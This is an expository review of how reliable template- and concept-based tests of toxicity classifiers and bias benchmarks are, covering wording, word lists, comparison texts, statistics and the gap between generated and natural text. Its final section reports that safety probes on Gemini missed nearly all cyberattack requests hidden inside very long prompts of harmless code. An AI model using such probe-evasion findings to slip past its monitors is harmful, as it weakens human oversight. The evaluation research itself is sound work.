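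For anger, the published figures are consistent with more than one explanation. Civil's False_Suff of 0.35 means that its average scores for abusive and harmless sentences differ by 0.30. Those averages could be 0.95 and 0.65, in which case the classifier raises far too many false alarms, or 0.35 and 0.05, in which case it misses much of the abuse but rarely flags harmless sentences. The second possibility would fit Civil's low magnitude score of 0.02, and the two tests would then not conflict. Reporting the two averages separately would show which possibility is right. The chance that a randomly chosen abusive sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one would measure how well the classifier separates the two groups, regardless of its calibration.

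### Significance, and one classifier tested twice

One problem with the unlabelled scores is that their significance depends partly on how many CAVs the researchers form. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that Civil isn't sensitive to negative descriptions of protected groups, because its direction score of 0.67 (standard deviation 0.05) isn't significantly different from the 0.5 (standard deviation 0.4) for random concepts. With 100 CAVs of each kind, this difference would give a t-statistic of about 4.2, which is clearly significant, but with ten of each it would be about 1.3, which isn't. The paper doesn't give the number of CAVs, but it was presumably small.

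That verdict is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 results for the same classifier. In 2022, very negative words in "They are [WORD]" scored 0.87 for toxicity, while random tweets scored 0. In 2023, the same frame scored between 0.19 and 0.48 for the four emotions, and none of these scores differed significantly from random. The later study used different word lists, a different kind of CAV and different comparison texts. The two papers alone can't show which of these changes was responsible, but they do show that changing the test can change the result from sensitive to insensitive for the same classifier.

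Besides advising against absolute scores, Nejadgholi and colleagues restrict the test to concepts already known to matter for the label and likely to be over-represented in the training data. They also warn that a classifier may still have flaws even if the test finds no false relationship.

Jigsaw's magnitude score for the protected groups (0.04) is no higher than for random concepts (0.05), and the paper concludes that the best classifiers did not over-rely on negative emotion. Yet Jigsaw flags most of the sentences that object to calling a group disgusting, over a wide range of thresholds, and the magnitude score alone does not show this.

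### Starting from the classifier's errors

*Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (2025), a later study of over-reliance, starts instead with comments that a classifier gets wrong. Garg, Singh and colleagues (a different team from the Garg, Perot and colleagues who studied swapped identity terms) trained a RoBERTa classifier on 36,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. Their concepts are five subtypes of toxicity, such as insult and threat, that human raters had already labelled, so they needed neither templates nor rated word lists.

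They measured the concepts with concept gradients, an existing method that doesn't assume a concept is a single direction. The tester trains a second network, g, to predict the concept, starting from the weights of the toxicity classifier, f. At each input x, the score is

CG(x) = ∇g(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²

Moving the representation along ∇g(x) makes the concept stronger. Dividing by the squared length of ∇g(x) scales the step so that the concept score rises by one unit for each unit of movement. CG(x) is the rate at which the toxicity score changes as the concept score rises in this way. Unlike a CAV, which points in the same direction for every text, ∇g(x) can point in a different direction for each one.

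CAV scores and concept gradients mostly agreed. Garg and colleagues compared them for five concepts and four groups of comments (toxic and non-toxic, each classified correctly or incorrectly), and the average scores had the same sign in 18 of the 20 combinations. The exceptions were obscenity and sexually explicit content in misclassified non-toxic comments, where the CAV scores were positive (0.016 and 0.048) and the concept gradients were negative (−0.030 and −0.021).

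Garg and colleagues consider the positive scores counterintuitive and suggest that the assumption of a single direction causes them. But these are harmless comments that the classifier flagged as toxic, and a positive sensitivity to obscenity would naturally explain that mistake. The comparison uses only 71 such comments, too few to settle which method is better. The paper also defines its average score as a mean of absolute values, which can't be negative, so the published figures must come from a different calculation.

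The word lists came from the 232 comments the classifier got wrong. From each one, a language model picked out words that may have caused the error, which gave 786 different words. It then sorted them into eight groups, and the researchers kept five. For each group, they averaged the absolute concept gradients over all comments containing at least one of its words.

Insult ranked at or near the top for every group whose results the paper describes in detail. The researchers take this as evidence that the classifier attributes too much to insults, but nearly half of the training comments (17,741 of 36,000) carry some insult rating. It is hard to know whether the listed words are special without the same calculation for randomly chosen words. A language model's answer about which word caused an error isn't evidence of the cause. Replacing the word and running the classifier again would test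 this directly.

Finally, Garg and colleagues tried to make a classifier less dependent on the listed words. They trained one on 4,000 comments, then retrained it after adding 1,000 toxic sentences that a language model had written without using words from the first list. On 200 comments from another source, the retrained classifier flagged 15 harmless comments as toxic, up from 9, and missed 9 toxic ones, the same number as before. Total errors rose from 18 to 24, although the paper states at one point that the added sentences reduced them. The new sentences also raised the toxic share of the training data from 50% to 60%. That alone could make a classifier flag more comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether avoiding the listed words had any effect.

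Other researchers have tried building the concepts into the classifier, so nobody has to search for them afterwards. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier with concept values that a person can inspect and change. It came close to an ordinary classifier on the main toxicity label but was less accurate on every measure reported.

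## Do the results hold when the wording, the words or the comparison set change?

The 2022 and 2023 tests by Nejadgholi and colleagues had opposite results for the Civil classifier, but several parts of the test differed between them. Other experiments change the wording, the words or the comparison texts one at a time. Most measure social bias rather than sensitivity to a concept, but they also use a few sentence frames filled from word lists.

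### Rewording the frame

The main experiment on wording comes from *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh took published templates for four tasks and reworded them by hand, trying to keep the meaning the same. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive, swapped in synonyms or added phrases with little content. A small group of language-processing experts voted on which rewordings to keep. The researchers kept the same words in the templates' slots and used a separate version of RoBERTa for each task.

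The sentiment test used seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 40 rewordings of them. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION WORD]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTION WORD] due to the situation." A paired t-test for each template compared the scores of the male and female versions. The male versions scored significantly more positive on six of the original templates, and the seventh showed no significant difference. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the result. In nine the difference was no longer significant, in three it became significant, and in one it favoured women.

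Twelve of those 13 changes were only between significant and not significant, which a small shift in the average can cause. Men scored significantly higher in 28 rewordings, and women scored higher in one. The direction of the bias was much more consistent across rewordings than the result for any single template.

For toxicity, Seshadri and colleagues reworded five templates from a later version of the set by Dixon and colleagues. They added up how far the miss rate for each identity term differed from the overall miss rate. The rewording raised this sum by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77, and lowered the matching sum for false alarms by 25%. But about 95% of the sentences come from one template, "[NAME] is a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]", so both sums mostly reflect rewordings of that template. Among the other four, the miss-rate sum rose for three and fell for one, from 5.60 to 2.19.

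The largest changes came from a task in which RoBERTa predicts a hidden word. Seshadri and colleagues measured whether a trait such as "smart" made a male or a female word more likely in the sentence, after correcting for the model's general tendency to predict one gender. They then counted the traits that made a male word more likely.

| Frame | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
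|---|---|---|
| "[TARGET] is [TRAIT]." | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "[TARGET] was [TRAIT]." | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "[TARGET] can be described as [TRAIT]." | 6.09% | 2.74% |

A tester would conclude that the model links most good traits with women if they used only "is", but with men if they used only "was". Changing the frame shifts the percentages for positive and negative traits together. The gap between them is never more than five percentage points, so a comparison within a frame is far steadier than the overall level. The percentages also exaggerate the change because, like a TCAV score, they count only the sign of each score. If many traits are just on the female side of zero, a frame that adds a little to every score moves most of them to the male side.

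These results all come from small models of a type released in 2019. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, November 2026) tested the effect of rewording on two current commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and TypeSafe's Jev-1.14. Both can work as classifiers, returning a probability for each candidate label instead of text. The models rated the average intelligence of the residents of 500 places on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9, given either the coordinates or the place name. There is no correct answer, but an unbiased model's ratings shouldn't follow wealth. The table gives the rank correlation between the ratings and infant mortality, which stands in for poverty. A negative value means poorer places tended to get lower ratings.

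| Version of the question | Jev, coordinates | Jev, place name | Luna, coordinates | Luna, place name | Luna's refusals, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.75 | −0.90 | −0.48 | −0.62 | 10% |
| Reworded introduction | −0.75 | −0.89 | −0.41 | −0.42 | 4% |
| Paraphrased topic | −0.73 | −0.83 | −0.58 | −0.60 | 0% |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.72 | −0.86 | −0.21 | −0.31 | 17% |
| Reversed scale | −0.76 | −0.87 | −0.49 | −0.01 | 61% |

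Jev's bias hardly changes. Luna's bias persists in every version except the reversed scale with place names, where its refusals rise from 10% to 61%. Those refusals may not be random, so a correlation based on the 39% of places that Luna still rated may not be comparable with the original one.

These results look more reassuring than those of 2022, but that may be partly because of the measure. A rank correlation is unaffected when all the ratings shift equally, whereas the share of traits leaning male picks up such a shift.

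### Can a ranking of models survive?

Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using their scores only to compare classifiers, so it matters whether rewording changes the classifiers' ranking. Selvam, Dev and colleagues tested this with two bias benchmarks in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022).

The first, Winogender, contains sentences about a worker and another person, with a pronoun that could refer to either. In one, an engineer tells a client that "he would need to make all future payments on time." The test measures how often the model links the pronoun to a different person when "he" is changed to "she". Selvam and colleagues added adjectives or irrelevant clauses like "who just returned from the beach", or replaced words with synonyms, and compared five models.

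On the original sentences, the medium-sized version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, changed its answer in 16.7% of pairs and the large version in 15.4%, a difference of three pairs out of 240. After Selvam and colleagues added an adjective clause about the worker, as in "The engineer, who was cruel, informed the client", the figures were 15.6% and 25.5%, so the large version looked much worse. The gaps between these two models and the other three tested were wider, and rewording did not reverse them. In all eight versions of the benchmark, both UnifiedQA models changed their answers more often than any of the other three.

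The second benchmark, BiasNLI, tests whether a model infers gender from occupation. "The doctor bought a bagel" doesn't settle whether "The man bought a bagel" is true, so the right answer is always "neutral". Selvam and colleagues negated the verb in both sentences ("did not buy"), which leaves that answer unchanged. The share of neutral answers fell from 41.6% to 13.4% for an older model based on ELMo and rose from 15.3% to 20.0% for a RoBERTa model, which reversed their ranking. Fewer neutral answers mean more bias, although the paper describes the fall as a reduction in bias.

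Negation would not be a fair rewording in a concept test, because "They are not terrible" is no longer an example of negative sentiment. Each rewording therefore needs a check that it still expresses the concept, like the vote that Seshadri and colleagues held.

### Changing the words

BiasNLI fills its templates from a list of 164 occupations. Selvam and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark 100 times, each time with a random tenth of the list, or about 16 occupations. The scores of three of the five models overlapped so much that their order depended on which occupations were sampled. Scores varied less with larger samples, partly because larger random samples from the same list share more of their words.

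Drawing samples from one word list can't show how the results would change with a different list. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) compared lists that different researchers had made for the same concept. They collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias, seven of which had reused lists from earlier work. In one test, they imagined a scholar asking whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained word vectors on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close several published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words.

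One list began with "woman, women, she, her" and another with "lady, nun, heroine, actress". The lists gave similar results for romance, but the results for history and biography varied widely. A scholar who used only one list could have found a clear difference between the genres or none at all, without knowing that the result depended on the list.

Some of the lists included words for the group being studied. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so measuring how closely women are linked with domestic work would partly compare women with women. Antoniak and Mimno recommend checking every result against an alternative list. They also note that the usual significance test, which shuffles the chosen words, does not account for words outside the list. They used vectors that represent each word the same way in every sentence. They expect the problem to extend to models like BERT,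 but did not test this.

There is one direct check of this kind for CAVs. In their April 2022 study of tweets, Nejadgholi and colleagues defined veiled anti-Asian abuse twice, with examples from two different datasets. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments had a TCAV score of 0.00 with one set and 0.32 with the other. For a classifier trained on tweets about East Asia, the scores were 0.87 and 0.70. The East Asia classifier was more sensitive with both sets, but the Wikipedia classifier showed some sensitivity with only one.

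Neither of the toxicity studies that used templates repeated its main test with words from a second lexicon. According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), the field has no standard for what evidence a bias measure needs before people can trust it, so no rule required this second test.

### Changing the comparison texts

When a CAV comes from a boundary between concept examples and random texts, it also depends on which random texts are chosen. In the April 2022 study, Nejadgholi and colleagues first trained boundaries, as Kim and colleagues had done. Their results varied so much with the choice of random tweets that they couldn't be reproduced, so the team switched to plain averages, which need no comparison texts.

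The 2023 study used trained boundaries again. The direction scores for its random concepts had a standard deviation of about 0.4, where the maximum for scores between 0 and 1 is 0.5. Scores for real concepts varied less in some classifiers than in others. For TweetEval, all four emotions scored 1 with a standard deviation of 0, while Civil's scores had standard deviations between 0.27 and 0.37.

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how far a larger number of random texts, N, can help. They keep the concept examples fixed and let N grow. Their proof needs some technical conditions, chiefly that the random texts lie on all sides of the average concept example and that the CAV approaches a fixed limit. Under these conditions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N. For a CAV formed as a difference of averages, the formula is

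Var(v) = tr(Σ) / N

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in a random text's representation. Doubling N halves the variance of the CAV. It also halves the variance of the slope at any given input, because the slope is just the CAV multiplied by a fixed gradient.

The TCAV score is different because it counts only the signs of the slopes. Suppose the slope is clearly positive at 50% of the inputs, clearly negative at 20%, and approaches 0 at the other 30% as N grows. At those last inputs, a tiny error in the CAV decides the sign. If these signs all change together, the score jumps between 0.5 and 0.8 from one run to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.15, however large N is.

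Wenkmann and Garreau saw this in practice when they raised N from 10 to 300 for models of images, tables, text, and images with text. The text experiments used hand-picked positive, negative and neutral adjectives, much like the word lists in toxicity tests. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N throughout, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same.

Averaging the scores from s independent runs divides the variance by s, so 25 runs would reduce the standard deviation in the example from 0.15 to 0.03. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs with a modest N to get a stable TCAV score. For a stable direction, they recommend a difference of averages with as many random texts as is practical. Reporting the average slope would also avoid the problem, since a slope near zero adds almost nothing to the average, whatever its sign.

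Independent runs need random texts that don't overlap. The 2023 study drew 200 tweets for each CAV from a pool of 1,000, which is enough for only five such sets. The proof also keeps the concept examples fixed, so it doesn't cover the choice of frame or words, which would still affect the CAV even with unlimited random texts.

### Words and frames are samples too

A psychologist who tests people's memory for 20 nouns and 20 verbs usually wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, so the words are a sample, just as the people are. If the analysis allows for chance only in the choice of people, a few unusually memorable nouns can look like a general difference between nouns and verbs. Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) report in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that his critique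 changed how psychologists analyse such experiments. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, tests that allow for only one of the two samples produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

In a concept test, the words are one sample and the frames are another. Suppose a tester puts each of W words into each of T templates and averages some measurement over all the sentences, such as the change in the toxicity logit. Three things make one sentence's result differ from another's: the template (with variance a), the word (variance b), and the way the particular word and template combine (variance c). The variance of the overall average is then

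Var = a/T + b/W + c/(TW)

A template's own effect is present in every sentence made from it, so adding words to the word list doesn't average it out. The table shows this for the invented values a = 0.01 and b = c = 0.04.

| Templates | Words | Sentences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.038 |

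With one template, the standard error cannot fall below √0.01 = 0.10, however many words are used. Ten templates with ten words each give a smaller standard error than one template with a thousand words, and need only a tenth as many sentences.

A tester with only one template won't notice the problem. The differences between the 100 sentences reflect only b and c, so the usual calculation gives a standard error of √(0.08/100) = 0.028, but the true standard error is 0.104. If the concept has no effect on average across templates, the tester will still find a significant effect at the 5% level about 59% of the time.

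The BiasNLI benchmark uses word lists to turn one template into about two million sentences. Seshadri and colleagues found that the share of neutral answers from their RoBERTa model was 0.114 lower for sentences about women than for sentences about men. When they put the template into the passive, the share was 0.175 higher for women. The two million sentences had therefore measured the difference very precisely, but only for one wording.

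Both toxicity studies used a single frame in each experiment. Their standard deviations come from resampling words and tweets, so they contain no information about a. To estimate it, a tester needs a crossed design, in which every word appears in every template. The variance between the templates' averages is then an estimate of a + c/W. If that variance is 0.0104 for ten templates and 100 words, and c is 0.04, then a is about 0.0104 − 0.0004 = 0.01. (The estimate of c comes from what remains of each score after subtracting the average effects of its template and its word.)

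Comparisons between groups are safer. In slides on the debate that followed Clark's paper, Schuurman (2011) notes that matching the items in the two conditions greatly reduces the bias. Templates match them perfectly, because "Women are [WORD]" and "Muslims are [WORD]" take the same words. Whatever a word or frame adds to both groups' scores cancels out, so *a* measures only how much the gap between the groups varies from frame to frame. The gap can still vary a lot. In the sentiment test by Seshadri and colleagues, which compared matched sentences about men and women, a third of the rewordings changed the conclusion.

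The tester writes the templates rather than sampling them at random, and ten near-copies of "They are [WORD]" would make *a* look smaller than it is. The formula is reliable only if the templates vary enough.

### An unreliable test, or a real sensitivity to wording?

One could reply that all these results show faults in the models, not the tests. If a classifier responds differently to "was" and "is", a user might want to know that. An ordinary classifier gives a sentence the same score every time, so a single output contains no noise. Selvam and colleagues partly agree, since they expect a model that truly understands language to ignore their changes. They also note that the same change affected different models differently.

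A crossed design can separate the two readings. The tester puts both negative and neutral words into each frame, then subtracts the average score for the neutral words from the average for the negative ones. To check whether the result repeats, the tester splits the words in half at random and calculates this difference for each half. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Outcome | Frame A, first half | Frame A, second half | Frame B, first half | Frame B, second half |
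|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

In outcome 1, frame A gives a much larger difference than frame B with either half of the words. The classifier is more sensitive to negative words in frame A, so the tester should report the frames separately. In outcome 2, a tester who used only the first half would draw the same conclusion, but the second half reverses it. Over all the words, the averages are 0.32 and 0.29, so the apparent effect of the frame came from the choice of words.

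A frame can also raise the scores of negative and neutral words equally, without changing the classifier's sensitivity to the concept. Changing "is" to "was" in the hidden-word task seems to have mostly this effect, since positive and negative traits moved together.

For a CAV, the tester should also repeat the calculation with new random texts in each frame. Otherwise, the tester could mistake variation caused by the comparison set for an effect of wording.

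Sometimes a new wording breaks the test, and only a control can show this. Wongso and colleagues also asked their two models to rate places for infant mortality, for which they had the true figures. In every version of the question except the one with a reversed scale, both models' ratings had a correlation of at least 0.54 with the true figures. On the reversed scale, Jev's correlation was −0.17 when places were given as coordinates and −0.10 when they were given by name, because Jev spread its probabilities almost evenly instead of reversing its ratings. Without this control, a tester might have mistaken the change for a new bias. In a toxicity test, profanities in the new frame would serve as the control.

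One template is not enough to show that a classifier relies on negative sentiment in general, even if results differ between templates because the classifier really is sensitive to wording. If the claim concerns only one fixed wording, such as a sentence that a company's software always produces, the term a/T drops out and one template is enough.

### Many labels, groups and concepts at once

Generated sentences are so easy to produce that a tester can run hundreds of comparisons. The October 2022 study covered seven groups, five bands of sentiment and six labels, for a total of 210 scores. If a tester compared each score with a baseline at the 5% significance level, an average of 10 or 11 comparisons would be significant even if the classifier had no real sensitivities.

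The 2023 study ran 30 significance tests, and its main text doesn't mention a correction for multiple testing. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The tests share words, tweets and classifiers, so they aren't independent and the true figure is different, but it is still well above 5%.

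The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. Holm's method gives the same protection but rejects at least as many false null hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the reported findings below 5%. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/30, then counts the results with the k smallest p-values as significant.

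Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. One result is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni and Holm are stricter, so they suit a tester who is about to claim that a classifier has one specific bias. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search through many groups and labels, when the tester will check the findings again with new sentences.

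Shuffling can account for the overlap between tests. The tester randomly reassigns the tags "negative" and "neutral" among the words, keeping each word's scores for all groups and labels together, then recalculates every comparison and records the largest difference. After a thousand shuffles, a real result should exceed the recorded difference in at least 95% of them. The shuffles use only the tester's own words and frames, so they don't replace a second lexicon or more templates.

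Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix p-values that count repeated CAVs as independent observations. In the April 2022 study, Nejadgholi and colleagues made 23 comparisons and required p < 0.001, which is stricter than Bonferroni. But they formed 1,000 CAVs for each concept. If these are counted as independent, one classifier's score of 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.32, would be 19 standard errors above the random score of 0, yet they count it as not significant.

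Assuming a different number of CAVs doesn't explain the paper's significance verdicts either. The paper reports a score of 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.40 as significant and a score of 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.12 as not significant, although the second is more standard deviations from zero. The verdicts must come from a different calculation than the one the paper describes. If testers publish the score for every word in every frame, readers can redo the calculation using words and frames as the samples.

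## How do generated sentences differ from natural text, and when does it matter?

Rewording the frames and changing the word lists shows whether a result holds for other generated sentences, but the result may still not hold for comments people write, because those differ from short template sentences in ways that new words and frames don't remove.

### What the frames leave out

Length is the easiest difference to measure. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) compared prompts adapted from Wikipedia with 17 templates from an earlier study of gender bias. The Wikipedia prompts averaged 16.4 words and the templates 4.2, while a generated sentence such as "They are terrible." has three.

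A tester can also count clauses and distinct words. "They are [WORD]." has one present-tense clause, and the sentences made from it differ by only one word. Real comments contain names, links, slang and misspellings. Missing context is harder to quantify, but *COBIAS* (2024) proposes a score for whether a test sentence contains enough context to measure bias reliably. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences about stereotypes, scored significantly lower than other benchmarks.

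How people use words is even harder to measure. They deny an insult, quote it to object to it, joke, or imply something without saying it. Templates can include some of these uses, and HateCheck has templates such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die." But "They are [WORD]." always applies the word directly to the subject.

Classifiers often get such cases wrong. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes systems that treat a quoted insult as if the writer meant it, and so block people who are arguing against abuse. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports the same mistake in models that detect hate speech in real tweets, along with errors on tweets whose meaning depends on context or spelling. Rude tweets that attacked no protected group were a larger source of false alarms, making up on average 38% of the 0.5% of tweets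 with the highest hate scores.

Sarcasm also causes errors. *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) includes a tweet that blames a commentator for driving Americans to join ISIS and ends "good job joe!!" Human raters had labelled it non-hateful, but a classifier trained on tweets from the same collection gave it a 98% probability of being hateful.

### False alarms and missed failures

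Generated sentences can mislead a tester in two ways. One is a false alarm, in which a generated sentence triggers a reaction from the classifier that no real text would. For example, if nearly all the three-word comments in its training data were insults, the classifier might give "Women are average." a high toxicity score because of the sentence's length. The tester would then report a bias against women that hardly affects real comments.

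The other is a missed failure, in which the classifier mishandles a kind of real text that the test never generates. A classifier could respond sensibly to every sentence of the form "They are [WORD]." and still flag everyone who quotes an insult to condemn it. Adding words to the list would not reveal this failure.

The same test can produce false alarms, which make a classifier look worse than it is, and missed failures, which make it look better. A tester therefore can't correct for the difference from natural text by assuming that generated sentences always exaggerate the classifier's faults.

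The risk of a false alarm also depends on how the tester uses the sentences. In a paired comparison, the classifier scores each generated sentence on its own. TCAV and the append test measure the classifier's response using real tweets, which are closer to ordinary text. However, an odd set of examples can still give the CAV a misleading direction.

### How much of a result can come from the frame

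Alnegheimish and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They gave each one the beginning of a sentence about a worker and measured the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Some prompts came from templates, such as "The metalsmith said that", and others came from Wikipedia, such as "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". They then replaced the name of the profession with "person" or deleted it.

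| GPT-2 version | Template, profession named | Template, "person" | Template, deleted | Wikipedia, profession named | Wikipedia, "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Small | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Medium | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Large | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.050 |

The gap was roughly three to five times as large with templates as with Wikipedia prompts. Between 56% and 77% of the template gap remained when "person" replaced the profession, so most of it had little to do with the profession. Some of it came from the model's general bias toward male pronouns, which all the versions gave a higher probability than female ones even when the prompt was only a start-of-text marker.

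The rest of the frame also affects the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she". The gap averaged 0.132 for "The [PROFESSION] slept because" but only 0.006 for "The [PROFESSION] wanted that", even though "he" was about twice as likely as "she" in both. Part of the reason is that a pronoun is more likely after "because" than after "that", which raises both probabilities and therefore the difference between them.

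This complicates the comparison with Wikipedia, whose prompts end in a joining word, with "where" as the first choice. A pronoun may be less likely after "where" than after "because". If so, part of the difference between the two sets reflects how often any pronoun comes next. Alnegheimish and colleagues report the ratio of "he" to "she" only for the templates, so we can't tell from their results whether this is the case.

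The Wikipedia prompts also have problems. They are definitions that the researchers shortened and edited by hand, not sentences about particular workers. Replacing the profession with "person" left the gap unchanged in the medium model and widened it in the large one. This may be because the rest of the definition still describes the job. Whatever the reason, the smaller gap isn't a clean measure of the profession's effect either.

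Alnegheimish and colleagues recommend natural prompts to avoid arbitrary choices of template, but they think it would be risky to call evaluation with either templates or natural prompts more accurate. Felkner, Lim and May (2025) reached a similar view of two other kinds of bias test in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*. The first compares the probabilities of words. The second, which they expected to be more realistic, checks which conclusions a model draws from a sentence. The results of the two tests barely correlated. The second test caught more cases in which an attempt to remove bias had not gone far enough, but it was also more sensitive to wording.

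### Abuse without abusive words

The clearest example of a missed failure comes from the April 2022 study by Nejadgholi and colleagues, who defined each concept with 100 hand-picked tweets. They called anti-Asian abuse explicit if it contained profanity, insults or rudeness that a reader could recognise without knowing about the pandemic. They called other abuse, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", implicit.

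The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments had a TCAV score of 0.00 for one set of implicit tweets and 0.96 for the explicit ones. A classifier trained on general abusive tweets from before the pandemic scored 0.00 and 0.92. Both had learned to react to abusive words, but not to this new kind of insinuation.

Labelled data showed the same pattern. The Wikipedia classifier had an F1 score of 0.69 on a dataset in which 85% of the abuse was explicit, and 0.27 on one in which only about 8% was. F1 combines the share of a classifier's flags that are correct with the share of abuse it catches. It tends to be lower when abuse is rarer, and 43% of the texts in the first dataset were abusive compared with 19% in the second, so the two scores exaggerate the contrast. The chance that a random abusive text scores higher than a random harmless one doesn't depend on how common abuse is. It was 0.74 for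 the mostly explicit dataset and 0.64 for the mostly implicit one, compared with 0.5 for guessing on either dataset.

Testing with a lexicon would have hidden this weakness. The list of concept words contains only words that raters judged strongly negative or angry, so "Asian people are [WORD]." can produce only explicit abuse. The Wikipedia classifier would probably have scored well on such sentences, and the tester might have concluded that it could recognise anti-Asian abuse in general. No lexicon from before 2020 could have included "wuhanvirus", and someone rating the word by itself might not see why it is hostile.

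The same limit applies to milder concepts. "I expected the battery to last a full day" is a complaint with no negative words. Searching real text for words from a lexicon doesn't solve the problem, because it returns texts with explicit wording. Nejadgholi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that datasets collected this way miss implicit abuse.

### From template sentences to real comments

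Borkan and colleagues tested versions 1 and 6 of Perspective's toxicity model on both the 77,000 template sentences and their large set of labelled comments. One of their measures is the chance that a harmless text about a given group scores lower than a toxic text about something else. If this chance is low, the model is likely to flag harmless mentions of the group.

On the template sentences, bias reduction seemed very successful. The measure rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for sentences with "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". Real comments showed more bias and larger differences between groups. The improvement was clear for most groups in comments of under 100 characters, but results changed much less when longer comments were included.

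The developers had added mostly short comments to the training data, where harmless mentions of these groups were especially scarce. The template sentences are also short, so testing with them could confirm that the fix worked only on short texts. Longer comments had shown less bias before the fix, but Borkan and colleagues still found bias in them in version 6.

The identity terms with the worst results in the template sentences broadly matched the groups with the worst results in real comments. The size of the difference between the two test sets is less certain, because real comments are harder to judge and their labels contain more mistakes. Both problems would lower a model's measured performance on real comments even if its bias were the same.

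Human raters also found references to identity that a list of terms would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god". A template test can't measure how a classifier handles such phrases unless its author has thought of them.

### Bias that appears only in context

Sometimes the context around the text matters most. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. The prompts told the models not to discriminate. In the simple version of the test, four open models had racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points in interview rates.

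Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture from a public careers page. All four models became biased, and Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

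Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. One of the two simple tests the researchers adapted already used real résumés, so real text alone would not have revealed the bias, which appeared only with the instructions and background that an employer might add.

One result from the same study is more encouraging for tests inside a network. Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender as differences of averages over simple synthetic paragraphs. They then moved each representation to a neutral midpoint along those directions while the model assessed candidates in the realistic setting. The gaps fell to under 1 point in most cases and never exceeded 2.5. The directions from simple text still captured race and gender in complex text, although simple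 prompts had been misleading about how much the models used them.

### Directions that fail on longer inputs

Some directions transfer less well. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal representations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short requests and conversations of several turns, but no very long prompts. They made long test prompts, of up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), by placing a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of harmless code.

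| Probe | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, highest average in a short window | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

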